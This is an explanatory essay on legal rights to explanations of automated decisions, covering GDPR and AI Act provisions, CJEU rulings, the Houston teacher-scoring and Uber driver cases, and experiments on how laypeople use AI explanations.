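
Goodman and Flaxman started the argument in 2016, when they concluded in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the GDPR would in effect create such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, that the GDPR contained no such right. They pointed out that lawmakers had considered putting the right in the binding text but left it in the preamble. They also noted that Article 15 repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which cover what organisations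 must disclose when they collect data, before any decision exists. On their reading, a person could learn how a system works in general but not why it reached a particular result. The plumber could find out that the lender considers income, time in the job and debt, but not why he scored 5. Wachter and Mittelstadt later proposed counterfactual explanations, which organisations could offer even without such a right.

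Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, answered that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, at the least to exercise her other rights. They also doubted the distinction between general and particular explanations, because someone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can often work out why it produced a given result. The plumber, for example, could calculate his 5 in a minute from the lender's formula and his own three figures.

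Edwards and Veale raised a different objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They argued that a right to explanation would be a poor remedy even if it existed, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use it. They feared that a nominal right would replace real control, much as clicking "I agree" replaces real consent. They put more hope in duties on the organisations themselves, such as impact assessments and certification.

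The right also has a large gap. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank employee who denies a loan on an AI system's recommendation. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply if the employee does more than rubber-stamp the recommendation. A lender could therefore avoid those rules by having a person take a real part in each decision.

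### What the court settled

The CJEU narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Otherwise applicants would get an explanation from neither company, because the bank can't explain the score and the agency, which can, would say it made no decision. A decision can still fall outside Article 22 if employees give real weight to other evidence, but how much weight is enough remains unclear.

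The SCHUFA ruling left open how much an applicant could demand to know, so the Vienna court kept its questions before the CJEU. In CK's case the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The ruling went against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi on this point. The Court used the recital to interpret the binding article, and it reasoned much as Selbst and Powles had. A person has a right to contest an automated decision and can't do so properly without understanding the reasons, so the information she gets has to be good enough for that.

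A court can't settle whether the right helps people much, and CK's experience supports Edwards and Veale's objection. More than five years passed between the ruling in her favour and the CJEU's answer, and even then her case had to go back to Vienna. Hardly anyone would pursue a €10 contract that far. But other people can now cite her case instead of litigating the same question, and a company that knows it will lose has less reason to fight. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how many organisations comply when an ordinary customer writes to them.

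### What an explanation has to contain

Under the ruling, a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The word "actually" means that the company has a legal duty to give an explanation faithful to the process it used. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK differed from the favourable one it described to her, it has to explain the difference.

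The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. According to the CJEU, a company can't meet this requirement just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, and the complexity of the model is no excuse. The plumber could perhaps use his lender's short formula if someone told him what the letters stood for and that he needed 10. Few people could use a formula of two hundred terms, so a company required only to disclose its formula could comply without explaining anything to them.

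The Vienna court's expert had wanted CK to receive considerably more:

- the personal data that went into her score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, for example an age band
- a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers

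With this information, CK could have recalculated her score and compared it with other people's, which would have been an excellent check on whether the explanation was true. But most customers would have found it unreadable, and the list would have exposed data about strangers. The Vienna court thought that only disclosure on this scale would let CK verify what the company told her. The CJEU did not adopt the list. It required an explanation that a layperson can follow, which is not necessarily one she can verify.

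The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficiently clear to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Lenders can compute this kind of counterfactual by searching for the smallest change to an applicant's data that would get them approved. The Court described this as one possibility that a national judge *may* accept, so a company can't assume that any counterfactual will do.

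A single counterfactual may well not be enough. The Court also held that the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The plumber's letter about staying in his job for two more years doesn't mention his debt, which the lender also used. A better letter would list what the lender considered, which was his income of €30,000, his one year in the job and his debt of €10,000. It would also include the fact that two more years in the job would have been enough, but clearing the debt alone would not. The same requirement helps the woman in the example from Martens and colleagues, whom a bank would have approved had she been a man. If the model used her sex and the explanation hides this, she can't understand which data the company used, even if the advice about her income is true.

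The plumber can demand a copy of his data under the opening part of Article 15(1) and correct a wrong figure. But he still can't check what the letter says about the lender's rule, because a false statement would look exactly like a true one. CK discovered a problem only because Dun & Bradstreet's account contradicted the refusal, and she would have missed a more careful misstatement.

### Who gets to see the secret

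Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was trade secrecy. In EU law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a company's secret or someone else's.

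The CJEU rejected that rule because the interests have to be balanced case by case, and a national law can't fix the outcome in advance. The GDPR protects trade secrets and other people's data, but under its preamble, that protection should not result in the person being refused all information. A company that wants to withhold something must now submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person receives all of it or only part.

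Suppose the plumber's lender claims that its three weights are secret. It would have to show them to the authority, which might decide that the plumber should learn the factors and a few changes that would have got him the loan, but not the weights. The authority would need to be careful about how many such changes it disclosed, since a few borderline cases can reveal the weights. It could also use the weights to check that the letter was true. A judge could likewise examine the expert's list of other people's scores without passing it on to CK.

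It is sensible to give the person an explanation short enough to read and an official enough detail to check whether it is accurate, because a single display does both jobs badly. But the person then depends on the official having the time and skill to check. A phone customer who receives a short, plausible and false explanation may never give any authority a reason to investigate.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

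The EU's AI Act of 2024 added a second right to an explanation, in Article 86. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that legislators added this right late in the drafting process. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and its Annex III lists the uses it treats as high-risk, including hiring, education, law enforcement and credit scoring.

A person can use this right when an organisation makes a decision about her based on output from a listed system, unless the system is for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She makes her request to the deployer, the Act's term for whoever uses the system under their own authority. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer owes her "clear and meaningful explanations"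 of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. If a bank employee considers the model's score and then refuses the loan, Article 86 can still apply, but Article 22 doesn't. Covering such cases is the new right's main contribution, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. CK would therefore still have to use the GDPR. For this reason, a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, predicted that Article 86 would remain secondary to the GDPR.

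Article 86 also doesn't cover every scoring rule. Under the Act, an AI system must infer how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. If somebody at the bank chose the weights 2, 3 and −4 by hand, the plumber would probably have no claim under Article 86, though the GDPR would still protect him if the refusal was automatic.

How much the deployer must explain is debatable. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, argues that the CJEU's reading of the GDPR should carry over. BEUC wants explanations to reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that people can complain to a market surveillance authority. It also wants deployers to volunteer explanations and to give reasons when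 they refuse one. These demands go well beyond the wording of Article 86, which covers the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. But BEUC has a point that people can't complain about a breach they can't detect. BEUC has asked the EU for guidelines.

Using credit scoring as its example, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that the technical methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that courts should interpret "explanation" broadly to include a justification. Telling the plumber that he was refused the loan because he had been in his job for only one year would explain the decision, but the bank would still have to justify treating a short time in a job as a sign of bad credit.

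Organisations that build on a general language model may also know little about it themselves. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a chain in which the provider of a high-risk system informs the deployer under Article 13, and the deployer can use this information to write its explanation to the affected person. The chain is longer when an employer sorts job applications with software built on a general model. The model's developer informs the software company, which informs the human resources department, which answers the applicant. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) warns that gaps can open along the way, since each explanation depends on what the companies further up have disclosed. Buyers can partly protect themselves through their contracts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)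 recommends that a company buying an AI service use the contract to secure enough logging and explainability to meet its own duties under Article 22.

### Whether Article 86 has started to apply

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU postponed the high-risk rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because the technical standards and national authorities they depend on were not ready. News of the delay could easily give the impression that the right to an explanation now starts in December 2027.

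The amendment did not delay Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, under "Remedies", and the amending regulation neither changes nor mentions it. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that obligations the amendments don't address keep their dates.

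Although Article 86 applies on paper, it may not yet cover any systems, which would weaken the plumber's case. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the rule classifying Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until that section takes effect. The plumber could reply that Article 86 identifies the systems by reference to Annex III, which already exists and lists credit scoring.

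The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is harder to get around. If a high-risk system is placed on the market before the high-risk chapter takes effect, the European Union's amended Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts a credit model that a bank is using today from the whole Act, including Article 86, unless someone substantially redesigns it after 2 December 2027. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

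A court might read the exemption more narrowly. The recital that explains it is mostly about giving providers time and sparing them new certification, and a bank doesn't need extra time or relief from certification to tell a customer why it refused her. But anyone who relied on Article 86 in December 2026 would first have to persuade a court of that reading. In some countries they would also struggle to find an authority to complain to, since the Future of Privacy Forum reported in summer 2026 that several member states had not yet appointed one. For now the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

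### Possible changes, and the United States

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a wider package of digital reforms. The article, which now gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, would instead list the conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lawmakers split off the package's AI amendments and passed them first. The rest was not yet law when those amendments took effect, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. The proposed wording would make automated refusals easier to defend, but it would not change Article 15(1)(h), on which CK won.

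American law has no general equivalent, though lenders must give reasons for refusing credit. They have to send these reasons without waiting for a request, which is an advantage over the European right, because CK had to know that she could ask. Colorado's new law will let people see and correct the data behind an AI refusal, but correcting data is only part of what the CJEU requires.

Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since July 2025, comes closer. People whom a company profiles for decisions with significant effects can question the result and learn the reason for it. Where feasible, they can also learn what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do next time. The act is more explicit about recourse than anything in EU law, which leaves counterfactuals to national courts. However, it exempts banks, so it wouldn't help someone whose bank had refused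 them a loan. California has adopted rules, binding on businesses from January 2027, that let people ask how an automated system used their data in a significant decision. Such rights are far from universal. India's 2023 data protection act lets people correct their data but has no counterpart to Article 22, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

### What the bookkeeper can demand

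All these rights belong to people whom someone else has made a decision about. They entitle the plumber to an explanation from the organisation that refused him, which he can use to challenge the refusal. The organisation doesn't have to give him a tool for probing the model. A clear and truthful letter is enough, though a lender may choose to offer a simulator.

The bookkeeper, who only asked a chatbot for advice, is in a weaker position. These are the European rules that come nearest to her case:

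| Rule | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person subject to a significant automated decision | An explanation of how her data led to the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person subject to a significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | An organisation that uses a high-risk system | Information for interpreting the output |
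| AI Act, Article 50 | Anyone who talks to a chatbot | Notice that it is an AI |

The chatbot's advice may affect her life more than the refused phone contract affected CK's. But she makes the decision herself, so the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't cover the advice. She can still ask the chatbot's operator for the personal data it holds about her, including her stored conversations. That data might show her that the system had stored something wrong about her mother, but it wouldn't show her how the system weighed her mother's illness against the salary. Neither CJEU ruling addresses the harder question of whether a network's momentary estimate of a user's age or mood counts as personal data that she can demand.

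Similarly, Article 86 doesn't cover her, because no organisation has used the chatbot to decide anything about her. She isn't a deployer either, because the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

Article 13 is much closer to her problem, which is knowing how far to trust an answer. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* explains that the article requires high-risk systems to be clear enough for deployers to understand the output and use it properly. This is nearly a definition of appropriate reliance, but the duty protects organisations that use high-risk systems. It doesn't cover a private person asking a general chatbot about a job, and the EU has postponed it to December 2027.

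The bookkeeper does benefit from Article 50, though she already knew she was dealing with an AI system. Since August 2026, the article has required companies to tell people this unless it is obvious, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

If she takes the advice and applies for the job, and the employer rejects her based on software that ranks applicants, she becomes a decision subject. She can then ask the employer for an explanation, subject to the doubts about when Article 86 applies. She would have a stronger claim to learn why a model ranked her fortieth than why another model recommended that she apply.

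The difference arises because, according to the CJEU, the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation so that they can contest a decision. The bookkeeper has no decision to contest, because she can ignore the chatbot. No law forbids the company from showing her more, but a claim that it *must* do so needs another basis, such as evidence that people who can inspect a chatbot's reasoning are less likely to follow bad advice.

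## The Houston teachers' scores: whether access to reasons lets people contest a decision

The EU's highest court gave CK a right to an explanation so that she could contest the decision about her. Teachers in Houston, Texas, already had a right to contest their dismissal at a hearing, but they could not check the score that counted against them.

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district judged many teachers partly by their students' progress on standardised tests. SAS, a private software company, calculated the teachers' scores with its EVAAS system and kept the formulas and code secret, even from the district. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued the district.

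### How the district used the scores

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes the calculation. EVAAS compared the average growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, which measures how uncertain an estimate is:

Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score ÷ standard error

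An index of 2 or more earned the highest of five ratings, and an index below −2 earned the lowest. Suppose a teacher's students fall 2.9 points short of average growth and the standard error is 1.5. Her index is −1.93, and her rating is "below". If they fall 3.1 points short, her index is −2.07 and her rating is "well below", although the 0.2-point difference is negligible next to the standard error.

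Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and 30% the year after. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it identified as ineffective by their scores, but removed only 20% to 25% of them in each of three school years. The union's president identified twelve members who lost permanent contracts over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts without going through termination proceedings.

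### Why a hearing was not enough

A Texas teacher facing dismissal had the right to bring a representative, hear the evidence, cross-examine witnesses and present her own case to a hearing examiner. But the district gave her only a general description of EVAAS, a guide to reading her results, and a list of the students the system linked to her, with the share of each student's instruction it credited to her. She didn't get the formulas, the code or the statewide test scores used for comparison.

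The district admitted that it didn't verify the scores either. The teachers' expert witness saw far more of the code than any teacher could, and still failed to reproduce the scores. Even if a teacher had found a mistake, the district wouldn't have corrected it promptly, because it would have had to pay to reanalyze every teacher's score, which might have changed everyone else's results. The judge, Stephen Smith, concluded that a teacher couldn't be sure her own score was right without the data behind every teacher's score.

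Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their samples no longer existed, so the men couldn't have them retested. They knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but an appeals court held that this was not enough and that they had a right to test the evidence for themselves. Smith held that the teachers had the same right.

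The district objected that the Constitution doesn't entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith answered that an agency that can't use a secret algorithm fairly should drop the policy and keep the secrets undisclosed. He also rejected the argument that the score was only one factor at a hearing, since no hearing officer could freely disregard the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers.

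The teachers' victory was narrow. They had also argued that EVAAS measured teaching poorly and was biased against teachers of certain classes. They lost on this point because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of their own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. They could therefore challenge the arithmetic behind their scores, but not the decision to use the scores. The ruling did not decide that challenge, but let it proceed towards trial.

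The two sides settled in October 2017. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores to dismiss teachers. The district had already ended its contract with SAS. In AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the national union, the local union's president said that none of the district's contractors was willing or able to meet the court's standard. The settlement protected teachers from the scores but did not let anyone see how SAS had calculated them.

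### The steps of contesting a decision

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define the part of contestability that depends on information. They call a decision contestable if the person it affects has information she can use as a basis for demanding its revocation, which includes a review, a correction or a rerun. They require evidence strong enough to trigger a review, but not necessarily strong enough to overturn the decision.

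Information is only part of the process, though. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analysed policy submissions from organisations such as Microsoft, points out that a person must first know that a decision exists and that she can contest it. The whole process has five steps:

| Step | Houston teachers | What a probing tool can do |
|---|---|---|
| Know about the decision | They received their ratings | Nothing, if the person doesn't know to use it |
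| Learn the grounds | They had only an outline | Show which facts counted, and how |
| Find an error | They couldn't check the score | Let the person test corrections |
| Reach someone with power to change it | They had a right to a hearing | Supply evidence, but not a hearing |
| Get a remedy | The district resisted recalculating scores | Nothing |

A probing tool would therefore have given the teachers the help they most needed, which was learning the grounds for their scores and finding errors in them. But if a bank ignores a refused applicant's letters, a better display of the model's reasoning won't solve that problem.

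### What counts as finding an error

Someone seeking recourse accepts the rule and looks for a way to satisfy it, while someone contesting a decision argues that the decision was wrong, so they need different information. The smallest change that would have got the plumber his loan is two more years in his job. If he would also have got it had he been of another race, he needs that fact to challenge the decision, even if the lender's measure of distance treats a change of race as much larger. Huang and Grote argue that he should be free to use that fact.

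Checking for such facts takes many comparisons. A hiring model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Checking two forbidden features therefore takes three comparisons, and checking ten takes 1,023, even if each feature has only one alternative value. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, so that they don't depend on the ones the company selects. A person with five queries would still have to guess which combinations to test.

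Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more sceptical of ordinary explanations. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a bigger loan would raise a refused applicant's chance of approval. They prove that such a conflict with common sense reveals only an error somewhere near the applicant's case, so the refusal itself may still be right.

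They identify better evidence. The most familiar kind is a wrong fact whose correction would reverse the decision. To find one, a person needs to see her data and try corrected values in the model. A Houston teacher could have spotted a student on her list whom she had never taught, but she couldn't have worked out how the error affected her score.

Another kind is relevant evidence the model never considered. A student accused of cheating can produce her drafts, and a teacher with a low score could point to good classroom observations. The Houston teachers alleged that the district pressed supervisors to align their observation ratings with the EVAAS scores. The district denied it, and the judge found that the facts were in dispute. If the allegation was true, the pressure made the ratings less useful as independent evidence against a low score.

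Freiesleben and colleagues also want companies to disclose when equally well-supported models disagree about a person. Suppose a lender could have trained ten such models, and four of them would approve the plumber while six would refuse him. Whichever answer is right, at least four of the ten are wrong. For a model picked at random,

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share approving, share refusing)

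which here is 40%. This is a good reason to review the refusal, but it doesn't show that approval is the right answer, since the four may be the ones that are wrong. Producing this evidence also requires the lender to train several models, so the plumber can't get it by probing the one that refused him.

### The Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases about drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers obtain their data, brought the cases in support of members of a drivers' union. The cases relied on the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions.

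In one case, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. Uber argued that two employees made the final decision. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's finding that this human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber hadn't shown what qualifications the employees had, and had given three of the drivers no chance to respond.

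The fourth driver lost because the right to information covered only fully automated decisions. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, so the court accepted that a person had really taken part. An interview may be worth more than an explanation, but it shouldn't have to replace one, since the driver could answer the accusation better knowing what the software had flagged.

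The other two cases concerned pay, the allocation of rides, and scores such as Ola's estimate of the probability that a driver was committing fraud. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on all three rulings, reports that the companies had to disclose the factors in a decision and their weights at an aggregate level. The drivers had to be able to understand the reasons. The companies could withhold some details to protect trade secrets, but not everything.

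The drivers won, but Uber didn't explain its decision straight away. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had given two of them further details of the human review but nothing about the automated part of the decision. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the union ADCU, says the penalty was growing by €4,000 a day. The drivers knew about the decision and had reached a court with power over Uber, but they still didn't have the grounds for the decision.

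Regulators later imposed a much larger penalty. CNIL, the French data protection authority, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that its Dutch counterpart fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated account deactivations. The case began with a complaint that a human rights organisation filed in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. A fine that large may well change how Uber treats drivers, but it came six years after the complaint, a long wait for someone locked out of an account.

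### Whether unions and auditors should do the probing

These disputes are a strong argument for leaving the probing to organisations. A single teacher could hardly have paid for an expert witness, and a single driver can't tell from his own records whether an algorithm cut his pay or whether he just had a bad year.

Worker Info Exchange can compare drivers because many have obtained their data. In September 2026 it launched a class action over Uber's pay and allocation systems. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, gives preliminary estimates by economists the foundation hired. Using trip records from drivers' access requests, they found that hourly earnings had fallen for 48% of drivers in the Dutch data, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. Uber will presumably contest these figures, which come from the claimants'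 side, but no driver could have produced even a rough estimate of this kind alone.

WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the rulings, notes that the court did not accept PDF files as a structured, machine-readable format. A PDF may be fine for a driver who wants to read his own data, but it makes it harder for an analyst to combine hundreds of records.

Even the Houston expert, who had training that the teachers lacked, could not reproduce the scores, because SAS still withheld too much. Organisations also often learn from individuals where to look for errors. A teacher knows which students she taught, and a driver knows why he took an odd route. An auditor who checks only whether a model treats groups equally could miss errors that the teacher or driver could spot. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* observes that a challenge to one decision can uncover a fault that affects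 many.

This happened in London. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of "gig workers"*, Worker Info Exchange's research and litigation led the city's transport authority to stop automatically barring drivers accused of sharing their accounts. The accusations were based on facial recognition or location checks. The drivers knew whether they had been at the wheel, and Worker Info Exchange could show that the technology was unreliable.

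Individuals therefore need enough access to notice that something is wrong, and a way to pass what they find to someone with more time and skill. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* goes further and proposes a right for groups to contest AI systems. The Houston teachers objected to EVAAS as a whole, so such a right would suit their complaint better than a series of hearings about individual scores.

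### A general right to contest AI

The Houston ruling depended on a public employer's constitutional duty, so it wouldn't help the plumber against a private bank. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose a broader American right to contest significant AI decisions, whether a government or a company makes them. They model it on due process, the principle behind the teachers' claim. American proposals had mostly favoured checking systems in advance, through audits and impact assessments, but Kaminski and Urban also want people to be able to challenge individual decisions.

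They compare designs along two axes. A legislator can write precise rules in advance or set a general standard for someone to interpret later. The law can also focus on procedure or give people substantive rights. A precise procedural rule might give the plumber 30 days to complain and the bank 30 days to reply. A general procedural standard would entitle him to a fair opportunity to be heard. A substantive right would specify when the reviewer must decide in his favor, for example when the bank used a wrong figure and the correct one would have got him the loan.

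Kaminski and Urban draw on existing systems, including American procedures for disputing credit card charges and removing copyrighted material from websites. These show that companies can handle large numbers of complaints, though a disputed charge is usually easier to investigate than a model's prediction. Reviews also cost money, and organisations often automate decisions to cut costs. A reviewer who trusts the machine too much may confirm its answer.

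The Houston teachers had a detailed procedure, but procedure alone was not enough because the district had no practical way to correct a single score. A right to contest decisions would have to include a duty to keep them correctable, which might rule out some systems before anyone argues about how to explain them.

### Whether appeals feel fairer or correct more errors

Experiments have mostly measured whether people *feel* that a process is fair. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which participants who could correct or appeal the result of a cooperative allocation task considered the outcome fairer. Earlier research on procedural justice found that people think an appeal is fairer when a new decision-maker hears it.

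A badly designed appeal can lose this advantage. In Myers West's study of content moderation, social media users complained that they had no clear instructions for appealing, received no reply and couldn't reach a human. An appeal process with any of these problems would still pass a checklist that only required an "appeal" button.

None of these findings shows that appeals corrected more errors. Feeling fairly treated can even reduce corrections, because people may accept a wrong decision instead of contesting it. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 people, and 40 of them appeal. If the bank adds a reassuring explanation and only 25 appeal, people could rate the bank as fairer even though 15 more of them miss the chance of a correction. A better experiment would plant known errors in people's files, give some of them a probing tool, and count how many errors each group gets corrected. It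 would also need to count challenges to correct decisions, since a tool that merely encouraged everyone to appeal would lead to more corrections without helping anyone tell a correct decision from a wrong one.

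## Experiments before chatbots: what laypeople do with explanations

For years, researchers have planted errors in AI advice to see whether explanations help people catch them. Most of these experiments predate chatbots that display their reasoning. Participants see a case, such as a product review or an apartment for sale, along with an AI's recommendation, and some also see an explanation. Everyone then gives their own answer, and the researchers count how often people follow the AI's incorrect recommendations.

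### Explanations made people agree

By 2020 many experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the participants. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, people with AI help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people follow its advice more often raises their scores.

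Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 crowd workers. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions like those in American law school admission tests. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% of the time on the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or a telling phrase. For logic questions, it was a short argument that a researcher had prepared.

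AI help raised accuracy in all three tasks, but adding explanations made no significant difference. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when highlights were added.

This tie hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on the other 8. If an explanation persuades a reader to accept one more right recommendation and one more wrong one, her score stays the same, but she misses an error she would otherwise have caught.

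The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. One participant stopped taking the advice after two wrong answers. The bookkeeper, by contrast, may not know for years whether moving was a good idea.

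Better explanations didn't solve the problem. Phrases that a researcher had picked by hand worked no better than the automatic highlights. Another version also gave an explanation for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less with the AI's recommendations in those cases, but their accuracy didn't rise significantly. Someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. Of the 409 participants who commented on how they had used the AI, only 17 mentioned using the explanation to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 had used it to read faster.

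### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Highlighted words reveal little about how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better when they can see the whole model. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, like the lender's rule. In its simplest version, each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot added $1,000.

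In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices in New York. Those who had a model all saw the same predictions for typical apartments, but the model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so the display was faithful and laypeople could read it. Yet on typical apartments they followed the model no more closely than people given the hidden eight-fact formula, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

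They then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, making it far too high. The formula showed the cause of the error, but people who could see it stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the visible formula no longer did any harm. In the fourth, with 800 people, the harm returned but essentially disappeared when a message warned participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula's numbers overloaded people and drew their attention away from the apartment. They suggest hiding such details until the user asks for them, and training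 a second model to flag unusual cases.

Professionals have similar trouble. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two common tools for explaining models and surveyed 197 more. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners. Those with access to such tools spent a fifth as long on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. Training and experience evidently don't guarantee that someone will examine a display carefully.

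### Empty and misleading explanations

If people are persuaded partly by the mere presence of an explanation, one that contains no information might also persuade them. This idea comes from an experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush, and 93% agreed if she gave the uninformative reason that she had to make copies.

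Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations with a mock diet app. Thirty people, all with an IT background, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch the app recommended salad. One group saw no explanations, one saw real ones, and one saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Trust ratings were similar for empty and real explanations, and mostly lower when there were no explanations. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did.

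The experiment is too small to settle much. If 4 of the 20 people would have picked the salad whatever the app told them, random assignment would put all 4 in the same group of ten about 9% of the time. No lunch choice was correct or incorrect, so the experiment measured whether people followed the app's suggestion, not whether they made mistakes. It does suggest comparing real explanations with both empty ones and none, because otherwise an experimenter can't tell whether the content had any effect.

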